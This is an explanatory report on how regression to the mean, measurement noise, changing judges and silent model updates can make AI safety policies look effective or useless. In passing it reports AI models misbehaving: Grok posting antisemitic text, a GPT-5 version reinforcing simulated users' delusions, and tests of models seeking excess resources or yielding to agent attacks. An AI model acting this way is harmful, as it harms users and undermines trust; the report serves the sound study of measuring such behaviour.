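# Did the policy work? Separating policy effects from regression to the mean in AI developers' safety metrics

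## What can move a safety metric besides the policy?

Policy evaluation is the attempt to find out whether a law, rule or programme had its intended effect. When an artificial intelligence (AI) developer, meaning a company that builds AI models, reports better safety numbers after a new commitment or law, the new measure may have caused the improvement. But safety numbers also change for other reasons, including regression to the mean, which is especially easy to mistake for success. Units picked for their extreme measurements tend to measure closer to their average the next time, so a more ordinary year usually follows an unusually bad one even if nobody acts.

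In an invented example, a developer has a bad year, in which a public database lists 40 incidents involving its chatbot. The developer then signs a safety commitment. The next year the database lists 30 incidents, and the developer credits the commitment with preventing ten.

The commitment here is the intervention, a word that covers any commitment, law, rule or company fix whose effect someone wants to judge. The yearly incident count is the safety metric, which can be any number that people use to track a developer's safety. The counterfactual is what the count would have been in the second year, the same year in which the database listed 30, had the developer not signed. The World Bank's *Impact Evaluation in Practice*, a handbook for people who evaluate development programmes, gives the effect of a programme as

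α = (Y | P = 1) − (Y | P = 0)

where Y is the outcome, P = 1 means that the programme ran and P = 0 that it did not. In the invented case the first term is 30. Nobody can observe the second, because the developer did sign.

By filling the gap with the number it had, 40, the company assumed that the count would have stayed at 40 without the commitment. Anyone who compares "before" with "after" makes the same kind of assumption, usually without noticing. The handbook calls the "before" value a "counterfeit" counterfactual and uses a made-up farming example to show that the error can go either way. Farmers harvest 1,000 kilograms of rice per hectare, take out small loans for fertiliser, and harvest 1,100 the next year. If there was a drought in the second year, yields without the loans would have fallen below 1,000, so the loans added more than 100 kilograms. If the weather improved, they added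 less. Before-and-after comparisons are still common. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026), for instance, compares AI incident risk in the three months before and after policy events, though only as descriptive evidence.

### What the numbers record

People track AI developers' safety with benchmark failure rates, expert indices and incident counts, and these record rather different things.

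A benchmark failure rate is the share of a fixed set of test prompts or tasks on which a model does something unsafe or wrong. It depends heavily on the test conditions as well as on the version of the model. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI), describes several leading models that earned "Good" or "Very Good" ratings on the safety benchmark AILuminate in ordinary use, but every model tested did worse when the prompts included deliberate attempts to break its safeguards. Stanford HAI also checked seven prominent models against a list of safety and responsibility benchmarks, and only one had developer-reported results on more than two of them.

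An expert index records a panel's judgment. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) comes from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. Seven experts read evidence on 37 indicators in six areas for nine companies, and gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew. The institute converted the grades to numbers from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+) and averaged them. Most of the evidence is what companies choose to publish. The institute acknowledges that this makes it hard to tell a company with poor safety practices from one that merely discloses little.

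An incident count is the number of reported events that meet a database's definition of harm, or near-harm, from AI. It leaves out harm that nobody noticed or wrote about, and the total depends heavily on who collects the reports. Human editors review each submission to the AI Incident Database, which listed 362 incidents for 2025. The OECD runs a monitor that gathers incidents automatically from news in many languages. Stanford HAI reports that the monitor's monthly count peaked at 435 in January 2026, more than the AI Incident Database listed for all of 2025.

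### Six parts of an observed change

Campbell (1969), in *Reforms as Experiments*, drew up a list of nine rival explanations that an evaluator of a social reform should try to rule out. Rearranged for AI developers' metrics, and with the amount of use added as an item of its own, the list yields this breakdown:

observed change = policy effect + shared trend + transient variation + change in exposure + instrument change + change in which firms are counted

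The policy effect is the part of a metric's change that would not have happened without the intervention. Sometimes it is obvious, as when xAI temporarily suspended text replies from its chatbot Grok in July 2025, after Grok had produced antisemitic posts and praised Hitler. The suspension itself stopped further text of that kind. The effect is usually harder to identify, and any other lasting change specific to that firm, such as a new model released in the same month, will be mistaken for it unless someone separates the two.

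A shared trend is a change that developers' safety metrics in general would have shown over the period anyway. Growing capability is one likely source. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, an essay on how much proof regulators should demand, cites work by Ren and colleagues, who found that many harmlessness benchmarks mostly reflected a model's general capabilities. Scores on such benchmarks should improve across the industry as models become more capable, with or without a safety policy.

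Transient variation is the part of a measurement that does not persist. For example, a trick for getting past a chatbot's safeguards may go viral one spring and add several incidents to that year's count but none to the next year's.

Exposure is the amount of use in which incidents can occur, such as conversations held or miles driven. If a chatbot's traffic doubles and each conversation is as safe as before, its incident count should roughly double. Traffic does not affect a benchmark failure rate in this way, because the number of test prompts does not depend on the number of customers.

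An instrument change, meaning a change in how a metric is collected or scored, can move the metric while safety stays the same. The Future of Life Institute added two indicators, on major safety incidents and on military use, and one reviewer between the two latest editions of its AI Safety Index. The earlier of those editions had new evidence because five leading companies took part in its survey for the first time (Cumming, 2025, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*). A company's grade can rise because the reviewers learn of a practice the company has had for years.

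An average can also move because the set of firms behind it changes. The previous edition of the index covered eight companies, and the 2026 edition added Mistral, which came last with 0.33. The nine scores average 1.27, and the eight without Mistral average 1.39, so including Mistral lowers the average by 0.12. The set of models can change too, as it did on Vectara's leaderboard of how often models insert false statements into summaries. The top models' rates ranged from 1.3% to 2.9% in one year's AI Index and from 1.8% to 5.4% in the next, but Stanford HAI notes that the second list contains different models.

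In the invented case, incidents could have fallen from 40 to 30 whether the commitment was useless or very useful. All the figures below are invented.

| Part of the change | If the commitment is useless | If the commitment is useful |
|---|---|---|
| Policy effect | 0 | −20 |
| Shared trend | −3 | −3 |
| Transient variation | −10 | 0 |
| Change in exposure | +8 | +8 |
| Instrument change | −5 | +5 |
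| Change in which firms are counted | 0 | 0 |
| Observed change | −10 | −10 |

In the version where the policy was useless, the developer had a run of bad luck followed by a run of good luck, and the database's editors fell behind on recent cases. In the version where the policy was useful, luck played no part, and the editors began to search more sources. The last component is zero in both because the count covers a single firm. Without the policy, the count would have been 30 incidents in the first version and 50 in the second, but the company would report the same result in both.

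### Why the timing of a policy creates bias

Transient variation needs separate treatment, and a simple model of measurement is enough to show why:

measurement = underlying level + transient variation

The underlying level is the value a metric would average over many repeated measurements under unchanged conditions. It belongs to the metric and is not a synonym for safety, since a doubling of traffic raises the underlying level of an incident count even if the chatbot is no more dangerous. Subtracting one year from the next gives

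after − before = (change in underlying level) + (transient variation after − transient variation before)

The first bracket contains every part of the breakdown except transient variation, which is in the second. Whether that variation seriously distorts the estimate of the policy's effect depends on when the intervention comes.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer's underlying level is 35 incidents every year, and that luck adds or subtracts five with equal chance, so each year has either 30 or 40 incidents. If developers sign commitments at times unrelated to their luck, the count averages 35 both before and after signing. A single firm's count may rise or fall by ten, but across many firms these changes cancel out, and an evaluator can treat them as noise.

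Now suppose that developers sign a commitment only after a year with 40 incidents. The next year, each is equally likely to have 40 or 30, so signatories improve by five incidents on average even if the commitment does nothing. Data on a hundred such firms would not help, because the noise is now a bias in one direction, and a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong number. The size of the bias depends on how well one year's measurement predicts the next.

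This second situation is the realistic one, because bad results push governments and company boards to act. xAI, for example, acted on Grok because of a scandal. J-PAL's *Regression to the mean*, a note from a research network that specialises in randomized trials of social programmes, makes the same point about medicine, schooling and housing, where programmes are often designed to start in response to extreme signals that may not last.

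The classic example comes from road safety. In 1955, 324 people died on Connecticut's roads, a record for the decade. On 23 December, Governor Abraham Ribicoff announced that anyone convicted of speeding would lose their licence for thirty days on a first offence. Deaths fell to 284 in 1956, and the governor said the programme had saved forty lives and called it "definitely worthwhile".

Campbell and Ross, in *The Connecticut Crackdown on Speeding*, place those two years in a series from 1951 to 1959. The fall after the crackdown was less than half as large as the rise just before it, and only trivially larger than the falls of 1952, 1954 and 1958. They thought it plausible that the record year had caused the crackdown, and therefore much less likely that the crackdown had caused the drop. Death rates also fell in 1956 in the four nearby states they used for comparison, and Rhode Island's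 fell further than Connecticut's.

The crackdown's defenders could still point out that Connecticut's traffic deaths kept falling through 1959 and that the gap with its neighbours kept widening, which a single unlucky year cannot easily explain. Campbell and Ross concluded that the decline was sustained but that there was "no unequivocal proof" the crackdown had caused it. A year later, Campbell leaned towards the view that it had some benefit.

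Campbell also advised officials who want to know whether their reforms work to take on chronic problems instead of reacting to momentary extremes. Failing that, they should delay the reform for a year or two so that one bad year does not decide its timing. This advice is statistically sound but often impossible to follow. Nobody would have wanted xAI to leave Grok as it was for a year to get cleaner data. Evaluators of AI policy will mostly have to work with interventions made in response to extremes, when their effects are hardest to measure.

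A safety metric can also move because the way it is recorded changes when the policy takes effect. Campbell and Ross warn that reforms very frequently bring new record-keeping with them. They cite a 20% jump in Prussia's recorded suicides between 1882 and 1883, when record-keeping passed from the local police to the national civil service. A rule that requires AI developers to report incidents could similarly raise the incident count, making developers look more dangerous even if they had become safer.

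### The cost of a wrong answer

If an evaluator credits a useless rule, the problem it was meant to solve remains, and the people responsible have less reason to look for something better. J-PAL describes a programme by the Camden Coalition that coordinated care for patients with frequent hospital stays. Their hospital visits dropped over the following six months, but in a randomized trial, visits dropped just as much among patients left out of the programme. Before that comparison, the drop had looked like success.

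Some improvements after a bad spell are real. J-PAL also reviewed 96 randomized trials of tutoring, which schools often give to pupils who have fallen behind, and found that it consistently improved learning. With AI incident counts, people may be more likely to wrongly dismiss a policy than to wrongly credit one, because the totals are rising. The AI Incident Database went from 233 incidents in 2024 to 362 in 2025. If a law had kept the 2025 total from being fifty incidents higher, a before-and-after comparison would still have shown an increase of 129, and the law would have looked like a failure. There is also a political reason to worry about wrongly dismissing policies. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* describes how industry used calls for more evidence to delay regulation of tobacco and fossil fuels.

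## Why does an unusually bad result tend to be followed by a better one?

Regression to the mean takes its name from a study of family heights. In *Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature* (1886), the English scientist Francis Galton compared the heights of 928 adult children with those of their parents, 205 couples. He multiplied the women's heights by 1.08 to make them comparable with the men's, then averaged each couple's heights to get a "mid-parent" height. The average height in this population was 68¼ inches. Children of tall couples were usually taller than average, but by less than their parents were. On average, a child's height differed from 68¼ inches by two-thirds as much as the mid-parent height did, so couples three inches above average had children about two inches above it. Children of short couples were likewise below average by about two-thirds as much as their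 parents.

Regression to the mean occurs even where nothing is inherited, although Galton attributed it to children inheriting partly from remote ancestors, whose average height is close to that of the whole population. *Assessing regression to the mean effects in health care initiatives* (Linden, 2013) gives two years of medical costs for chronically ill members of a health plan, while the plan ran no programme for their conditions. In three disease groups, the most expensive fifth of patients cost about $20,000 to $27,000 each in the first year and $7,000 to $10,000 in the second. The cheapest fifth rose from less than $300 each to between $4,700 and $8,000. An ineffective programme for the most expensive patients would have appeared to cut their costs by half or more.

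### The formula

The model of measurement as underlying level plus transient variation is enough to derive the effect. Imagine that an evaluator measures many developers twice, and that nothing about them changes in between:

first value = U + e₁

second value = U + e₂

U is a developer's underlying level, and e₁ and e₂ are the transient parts. These average zero, and neither gives any information about the other or about U. The two measurements have only U in common, so their covariance (the amount by which they vary together) is simply the variance of U. Dividing by the total variance of a measurement gives the correlation between the two:

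ρ = variance of U / (variance of U + variance of e)

This is the reliability of the metric. It is 1 if there is no transient variation and 0 if the developers differ only by luck. When two measurements are equally variable, ρ is also the slope of the best straight-line prediction of one from the other. The line passes through the mean of both, which gives

expected second value = mean + ρ × (first value − mean)

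and, after subtracting the first value from both sides,

expected change = −(1 − ρ) × (first value − mean)

In an invented example, failure scores have a mean of 50, a standard deviation of 10 (the typical distance from the mean) and ρ = 0.6, and higher scores are worse. A developer that scores 70 is 20 points worse than average. Among developers with that score, on average 12 of the 20 points come from their underlying level and 8 from bad luck. The 12 points will remain at the next measurement, but luck at that measurement averages zero, so the expected second score is 62. Similarly, a developer that scores an excellent 30 has an expected second score of 38, so any policy it adopted in between will look harmful.

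In the earlier invented example, developers had either 30 or 40 incidents a year, and all had the same underlying level of 35. In that case ρ is 0, so the whole excess of five incidents disappears on average after a bad year.

Healy and Goldstein (1978), in *Regression to the mean*, give a more general version for measurements that differ in their means or in how widely they spread:

expected second value = second mean + ρ × (second SD / first SD) × (first value − first mean)

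where SD is the standard deviation. The ratio matters because people often read the slope of such a line as if it were the correlation. *Imprecision Can Promote Illusions of Understanding* illustrates this with heights: if parents' heights have a standard deviation of 2 inches, children's 2.8, and the correlation is 0.5, the slope is 0.7. A parent two inches above average is one standard deviation above it. The predicted child is 1.4 inches above average, which is only half a standard deviation. The spread of an AI benchmark can change in a similar way, for instance when the test becomes so easy that most developers bunch near a perfect score.

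### What makes reliability high or low

Reliability depends on the group of developers as well as on the metric. In the invented scores, underlying levels account for 60 of the total variance of 100 and transient variation for the other 40, so reliability is 0.6. If an evaluator gives the same test to a few similar leading firms, the transient variance might still be 40 while the variance in underlying levels is only 10. Reliability then falls to 10/50, or 0.2, and a bad score in this group is mostly bad luck. An evaluator who applies a value of ρ from a broad survey of developers to the top five could therefore badly underestimate regression to the mean.

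The correlation ρ also depends on the time between measurements. Healy and Goldstein point out that even with perfect measurement, ρ falls below 1 if units change at different rates. Two scores a week apart should correlate more strongly than two scores a year apart, particularly for firms that replace their models every few months. Judging a policy therefore requires the correlation among similar developers without the policy, over the same interval as the before-and-after comparison, which can't be estimated from one pair of scores from one firm.

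### When a threshold picks the developers

Regulators may act on every developer whose result is worse than some cutoff. If scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, the average fall to expect in that group without any policy is

expected fall = σ(1 − ρ) × φ(z) / (1 − Φ(z)), with z = (c − μ) / σ

Here μ is the mean of all developers' scores, σ is their standard deviation and c is the cutoff, so z is the number of standard deviations between the mean and the cutoff. φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ(z) is the share of the curve's area below z, so 1 − Φ(z) is the share of developers above the cutoff. Those developers score on average φ(z) / (1 − Φ(z)) standard deviations above the mean. The formula is therefore the earlier one, with the group's average excess replacing a single firm's.

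In the invented data, let a regulator select every developer with a failure score above 60. Then z = 1, φ(1) is 0.242 and 1 − Φ(1) is 0.159, so the selected developers are about 1.525 standard deviations above the mean, with an average score of 65.3. Their expected second average is 50 + 0.6 × 15.25, or 59.2. The fall is about 6.1 points, and the regulator has not done anything yet. A stricter cutoff or a less reliable metric makes it larger, as these values for the same invented scores show:

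| Reliability | Cutoff 50 | Cutoff 60 | Cutoff 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| ρ = 0.6 | 3.2 | 6.1 | 9.5 |
| ρ = 0.3 | 5.6 | 10.7 | 16.6 |

Linden tested the formula on simulated medical costs with a mean of $5,000 and a standard deviation of $1,350. The test selected the costliest fifth of 10,000 patients and repeated the exercise 10,000 times. With a correlation of 0.25 between the two years, the selected group's costs fell by about $1,418, within a dollar of the formula's prediction. With a correlation of 0.75, they fell by $473, again as predicted.

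The formula's predictions were much less accurate on real, skewed data. Linden used physical health scores from 118 people in the control group of a health-coaching study, who received no coaching. The 34 with the poorest scores improved by 8.3 points in three months, whereas the formula predicted 3.4. An evaluator who relied on the formula would have credited a programme that had no effect with nearly five points of improvement. The formula may also be inaccurate for AI incident counts, which are unlikely to follow a bell curve because they cannot go below zero but can rise sharply after a single scandal.

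### What regression does not do

Regression to the mean is a statement about averages over many firms, not a force that pulls each firm back, so any one of them can go the other way. With ρ = 0.6, second scores still scatter around their expected value with a standard deviation of 8 (from σ√(1 − ρ²)). A developer that scored 70, with an expected second score of 62, has about a one-in-six chance of doing even worse next time. After a year of bad luck, the next year's luck is on average neither good nor bad, and that is enough to improve the expected result without any good luck to offset the bad.

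The effect also runs backward in time, so no force can be causing it. When Galton started from the children instead of the parents, he found that the mid-parents' heights departed from the average by only one-third as much as the children's did. (The fraction is smaller than two-thirds because an average of two people's heights varies less than one person's height.) Senn (2011), in *Francis Galton and regression to the mean*, calls it both deep and trivial that tall people have, on average, parents less tall than themselves, just as tall parents have less tall children. This is a statistical fact that would hold without any genetics. In the invented data, the developers above 60 this year averaged 59.2 both last year and next year.

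*Combined bias suppression in single-arm therapy studies* describes patients who seek treatment when their symptoms peak, and uses the term "egression from the mean" for the worsening beforehand. If the pattern of ups and downs stays the same, the worsening and the later improvement are equally large. An evaluator with data from before the bad year should therefore compare the metric's rise before that year with its fall afterward. Regression alone could bring the metric back to its earlier level, but a fall well below that level is harder to explain that way.

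Another mistake is to conclude that firms are becoming more alike. In *The Triumph of Mediocrity in Business* (1933), the statistician Horace Secrist argued from company data that businesses were converging on the average. Harold Hotelling pointed out the error the same year, but Kelly and Price (2005) note that other prominent economists have since repeated it. The best firms do get worse on average and the worst get better, but others move out from the middle to take their places. In the invented scores, the expected second values have a variance of 36 (ρ² × 100), and the scatter around them adds 64, which restores the original 100. To tell whether developers are converging, an evaluator must compare the spread of all their scores in both years.

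People whose results move from average to extreme are easy to miss. Senn simulated the blood pressure of 1,000 people at two times with no treatment in between. The average was close to 90 both times, and the correlation between the two readings was just under 0.8. At the first reading, 285 people were above 95, the cutoff for high blood pressure, and their average had fallen by more than 2 points at the second. In many clinical trials, doctors would have followed up only those 285 and never seen the people whose pressure was normal at first and then rose. A regulator that watches only the developers that had scandals last year will likewise miss those that are starting a bad year now.

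Finally, the bias disappears if who is treated, and when, is unrelated to transient variation. Campbell and Ross contrast a crackdown with a tornado, since researchers can be confident that the conditions they measured beforehand did not cause the tornado. A law that covers all AI developers above a certain revenue comes closer to meeting this condition than an order against the one firm in the news, because revenue does not depend on that year's luck with safety tests. But if legislators pass the law after a bad year for the whole industry, every firm it covers may improve the following year through regression to the mean alone.

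### Which mean?

So far "the mean" has been the average of all developers, but a firm belongs to several groups at once, each with its own average. Healy and Goldstein give the example of a father who is 180 cm tall. If we know only that he comes from a population that averages 160 cm, and the correlation between fathers' and sons' heights is 0.5, his son's expected height is 170 cm. If we then learn that he belongs to a social class that averages 166 cm, the expected height rises to 173 cm. The estimate changes only because the father's height is closer to his class's average than to the population's.

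The same holds for the invented developer with a failure score of 70. Against an industry mean of 50, its expected next score is 62. If it makes only small, cheap models, and developers of such models average 60, its expected score is 66, and regression accounts for four points of improvement instead of eight. However, members of a narrow group tend to resemble one another, so ρ is usually lower within it. With ρ = 0.4, the expected score would be 64. An evaluator should use the most specific group for which the mean and ρ are both reasonably well known. For a firm with a long record, that may be the firm's own history. If the mean is unknown, *Regression toward the mean* (Ostermann, Willich and Lüdtke, 2008) suggests repeating the analysis over a range of plausible means to find out for which of them a treatment effect is likely.

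When the whole field is changing, scores regress toward a moving average. Campbell and Ross note that a time series regresses toward its trend line, which may go up or down. If the invented industry average improves from 50 to 45 in the second year, the developer that scored 70 has an expected score of 45 + 12, or 57. Of that 13-point improvement, eight points come from regression and five from the shared trend. If the average instead worsens to 60, the expected score is 72. The developer then looks slightly worse than before, which hides the eight points that regression took off its score.

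### The Connecticut crackdown again

Governor Ribicoff may have cracked down on speeding because road deaths reached a record 324 in 1955, so the fall to 284 in 1956 is hard to interpret. Campbell and Ross add that the choice of state could matter as well as the year, because a state with an exceptionally high death rate was the most likely to try such a measure.

The policy was a real change in enforcement. A second conviction brought a sixty-day suspension and a third an indefinite one, and the governor, who appointed the local judges, threatened not to reappoint lenient ones. The state suspended 5,398 licences for speeding in the first half of 1956, up from 231 in the same months of 1955. But courts and drivers partly undermined the policy. Courts acquitted a larger share of accused speeders, and convictions for driving on a suspended licence rose from almost none to between 4% and 6%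 of all suspensions.

After only three months, with ten fewer deaths than the year before, Ribicoff spoke of "positive proof" that people were driving better. By the start of September, after a terrible late summer, the total was 194, compared with 195 a year earlier. Officials then argued instead that deaths had risen 7% nationally and that Connecticut's drivers had covered 100 million more miles without more deaths. These were better arguments than the original one because they were attempts to account for the national trend and the amount of driving.

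Campbell explained that one could in principle use the correlation between successive years to work out how much of the fall of 40 deaths was regression, but that the series was too short to do so with any confidence. A rough calculation is still possible, using that correlation as ρ. If a year's excess normally disappears by the next year (ρ = 0), regression alone accounts for the whole fall if Connecticut's normal level at the time was 284 deaths. If half the excess normally persists (ρ = 0.5), the normal level would have to be 244. Neither figure is far-fetched. The rise in 1955 was more than twice as large as the fall in 1956, so fewer than 244 people had died in 1954. The crackdown's first year therefore does poorly on the check described above, because deaths stayed above their level before the bad year.

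The comparison states were New York, New Jersey, Rhode Island and Massachusetts. Deaths per 100,000 people rose in 1955 in Connecticut and three of these four states, then fell in all five states in 1956, so part of both the rise and the fall was probably common to the region. The governor's best evidence is still the widening gap in later years. Rhode Island's jump and drop were the most like Connecticut's, but its rate then climbed steadily from 1957 to 1959 while Connecticut's kept falling.

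Something else specific to Connecticut might explain the gap. The state police, for example, had begun to use unmarked cars and much more radar in July 1956, so the licence suspensions may not account for all of it. Comparing Connecticut with neighbouring states could also understate the crackdown's effect if it slowed traffic there too, as Campbell and Ross suggest it might have. More distant states would avoid that problem but would probably have different weather and driving habits.

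A companion article, *Analysis of Data on the Connecticut Speeding Crackdown as a Time-Series Quasi-Experiment* (Glass, 1968), used monthly deaths per 100 million miles driven, covering 60 months before the crackdown and 48 after it. The rate in December 1955 was the highest in five years. It dropped sharply in January, but it had also dropped from December to January in most other years, so Glass removed the usual seasonal pattern. After this adjustment, Connecticut's rate fell by about 0.41 deaths per 100 million miles relative to the average of the four other states. If the crackdown had no effect, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 6.5% of the time. More than half of the difference came from estimated increases in the other states, and Connecticut's own fall was too small to be conclusive.

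Glass took this as fairly reliable evidence of an abrupt drop, but not of its cause. The test shows how often ordinary fluctuation would produce such a difference if the date of the crackdown were unrelated to the death rate, but Ribicoff had probably acted because the rate was so high. Glass acknowledged that none of the calculations corrected for this and that it was unclear how to do so.

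## How much do scores and incident counts vary when safety has not changed?

Connecticut's record of road deaths was too short to reliably estimate ρ, the correlation that determines how much regression to expect. Most AI developers have an even shorter record, but a benchmark, unlike a year of traffic, can be rerun an hour later. Researchers have recently begun to repeat safety tests this way, and their results show roughly how noisy the scores are.

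### Prompts and answers

In an invented test, a model fails on 10% of 300 prompts. If the prompts are an independent random sample, the standard error of the failure rate (its typical distance from the rate over all the prompts that the test could have used) is

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.1 × 0.9 / 300) = 0.017

or 1.7 percentage points. Two tests with separate samples both have this error, so the standard error of the difference between them is √2 times as large, about 2.4 points. In 95% of such comparisons, the two scores of an unchanged model will be within 4.8 points of each other (1.96 standard errors). A developer could therefore report that its failure rate fell from 12% to 8% when nothing had happened except a new draw of prompts.

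These formulas are standard in other sciences. When Miller (2024) explained how to apply them to language models in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, AI developers mostly reported scores without any margin of error. Miller also warned that the simple formula gives too small a standard error when prompts come in clusters. A benchmark may contain several wordings of the same dangerous request, and a model that refuses one will probably refuse the others. If the 300 prompts were really 50 requests in six wordings each, and the wording never affected the result, the standard error would be 4.2 points instead of 1.7. Miller's correction adds the covariance between prompts in the same cluster. On DROP, a reading test that asks many questions about each passage, the correction raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

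Sampling error has two parts, because chatbots choose their words partly at random and can refuse a request one minute and comply the next. Suppose that the invented model always handles 80% of possible prompts safely and fails on the other 20% half the time. Its failure rate is still 10%. Of the variance p(1 − p) = 0.09, the choice of prompts accounts for 0.04 and the randomness of the answers for 0.05. An evaluator can remove the first part from a before-and-after comparison by using the same prompts both times and subtracting the results prompt by prompt, which Miller calls a paired comparison. Averaging several answers to each prompt reduces the second part. The table shows how far apart, in percentage points, two scores of this unchanged model could be in 95% of comparisons:

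| | One answer per prompt | Five answers per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| New prompts each time | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| Same prompts both times | 3.6 | 1.6 |

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) found that two typical models had to differ by 11 points on HumanEval, a coding test with 164 problems, for the difference to be statistically significant. Pairing or averaging alone lowered this to 8 points, and using both lowered it to between 2 and 4. An evaluator comparing several developers at once can use the statistical model in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026), which extends Miller's formulas to more than two language models.

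Reusing prompts also affects regression to the mean. If a model happens to do badly on a particular set of 300 prompts, it will probably do badly on them again next year, so this bad luck is part of the metric's underlying level and does not regress. If the benchmark draws new prompts every year, the bad luck is temporary and the score tends to recover.

Testing a model on more prompts of the same kind cannot show how it would do on another kind. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) describes a small Llama model that researchers trained further on mathematics problems. This model gave harmful answers much less often than the original model on one safety benchmark, but more often on another.

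### What repeated safety tests found

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four small open models, 20 times each, varying the random seed and the "temperature", the setting that controls how random a model's output is. A judge model labelled every answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the prompts did not get the same label all 20 times. At a temperature of zero, which should remove nearly all randomness, 5% to 12% of prompts still changed label between runs, compared with 13% to 24% at the highest temperature. The label changes were concentrated in borderline cases. For one model examined more closely, 89% of copyright-related requests were unstable, but none of the 15 requests about self-harm were.

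A benchmark score is an average, so many of the changes cancel out. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, measured how much variation remains. One test has 180 questions about whether a model would take more resources or influence than its task needs. Kaplan ran it twice on each of 40 versions of two small open models, and the two scores typically differed by about 3 points. Only two of the 40 differences were statistically significant, the number expected by chance. Short tests were much less sensitive. With 35 harmful requests, Kaplan could reliably detect only changes of at least 11 points, and in some comparisons only changes of at least 23 points.

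*SkillSafetyBench* (2026) ran the same 60 attacks three times on AI agents, meaning models that carry out tasks with software tools. The overall success rate stayed fairly stable, and in 27 of 30 risk categories the number of successful attacks varied by at most one. However, the categories averaged only two attacks each, so these counts had little room to vary.

The leading models may also be more consistent than the small ones in these studies. *CyclicJudge* (2026) reports that more capable models gave more consistent answers on MT-Bench, a test of general conversation. If so, Larsen's figures are too pessimistic for the largest developers, but nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on their current models.

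### The automated judge

Most large safety tests use an AI model to judge whether each answer is harmful. A judge is usually consistent with itself. When Kaplan had the same judge score 600 replies twice, it gave 98.5% of them the same label both times. Different judges agree much less. Larsen's two judges gave the same label to 89.1% of answers, and some agreement was inevitable because most answers were plain refusals. After correcting for chance, their agreement was 0.62 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

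*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) estimates how much different sources of error contribute to the uncertainty of an average safety score. Three AI judges scored 141 answers by four well-known models to prompts from AILuminate, the safety benchmark mentioned earlier. Differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for 43.8% of the variance, and their disagreements about particular answers for another 16.7%. The wording of the judges' instructions contributed less than 0.5% on its own, but differences in how the judges reacted to it added 12.4%. In this and a second application, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than ones that included all these sources.

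Wording may have a larger effect on other tests. Messing cites work by Sclar and colleagues in which changing only the format of the questions moved a model's accuracy by as much as 76 points. That was not a safety test, but the result is a reason to keep the wording the same before and after a policy.

A judge's strictness matters little if the same judge scores both rounds, because it raises or lowers both scores. Changing judges between rounds can change the score even if the answers stay the same. In *BMMS*, Rhodes and Singer (2026) had three judges score the same stored answers for compliance with published rules. The ranking of the models hardly changed, but one model's score varied by 0.216 on a scale from 0 to 1. For GPT-4o, the estimated rate of violating the strictest rules in OpenAI's own specification was 22.5%, 35.0% or 42.5%, depending on the judge. A company that switched from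 the strictest of these judges to the most lenient could report that it had nearly halved its violations, even though the answers were the same.

### Updates that nobody announces

A standard error calculated from a single run leaves out anything that affects all the prompts at once. Kaplan found that the scores of an unmodified model varied by up to about 3 points between servers. Companies also change their products without telling users, which can shift scores by much more.

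Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, asked five chatbot configurations the same questions twice a day for 30 days. The questions were about government policy, but the design suits safety tests equally well. Two ratings of the same presidential action by the same chatbot on the same day differed by an average of 0.27 to 0.55 points on a scale from −5 to +5. The average difference between ratings on consecutive days was 0.08 to 0.20 points larger, probably because Vasilyev shuffled the questions every day.

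Some chatbots also changed abruptly during the month. Mistral's ratings became milder on the day its interface changed, and they stayed that way. Claude Opus 5 normally gave a neutral rating of zero to at most 2.5% of the actions, but on five days in one week it did so for 8% at one setting and 14% at another. It then returned to normal, and Vasilyev could not find the cause. Anyone who had tested Opus only on those days would have measured a temporary state. Repeating the test on several other days would have revealed the problem, but asking ten times as many questions would not have.

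Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, found a far larger change in a safety test. They simulated conversations with users who had delusional or conspiratorial ideas, and compared the results with those of an earlier project that used the same opening prompts. In August 2025, a version of GPT-5 that OpenAI provides to developers showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing delusions, as helpful behaviour. In October, the ratio was roughly reversed, although the model's name had not changed. GPT-4o's results were roughly the same both times, so a difference in procedure probably does not explain the change. OpenAI had probably updated the model. If so, the improvement was real, but an evaluator who did not know about the update might have attributed it to any law or commitment that happened to be introduced in September.

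### Incident counts

We can't rerun a year to see how much its incident count would vary by chance, so the usual substitute is a statistical model. If incidents occur independently and at a constant rate, yearly counts follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. A developer that averages 9 incidents a year then has a standard deviation of √9, or 3, a third of its average. For a database that averages 400 a year, the standard deviation is 20, a twentieth of the average.

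Small counts can therefore fall a long way by chance. Suppose that an invented developer has 9 incidents in the year before a commitment and 4 in the year after. If the rate did not change, each of the 13 incidents was equally likely to fall in either year, like 13 tosses of a fair coin. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 9 to 4, in either direction, is

2 × (1 + 13 + 78 + 286 + 715) / 2¹³ = 0.27

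where the numbers in brackets count the ways to get 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 heads. A fall of more than half is thus compatible with no change at all. It is also compatible with a very effective commitment, since the 95% confidence interval runs from a 90% fall in the rate to a 59% rise. The second count would have had to be 1 or 0 for the result to be significant at the usual 5% level. If the developer signed because of its bad year, a fall is even more likely than this calculation implies.

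The AI Incident Database counted 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, an increase of 129. If the rate had been constant, the difference between the two years would have had a standard deviation of about √(233 + 362), or 24. The actual increase was more than five times that, which would happen by chance less than once in a million pairs of years.

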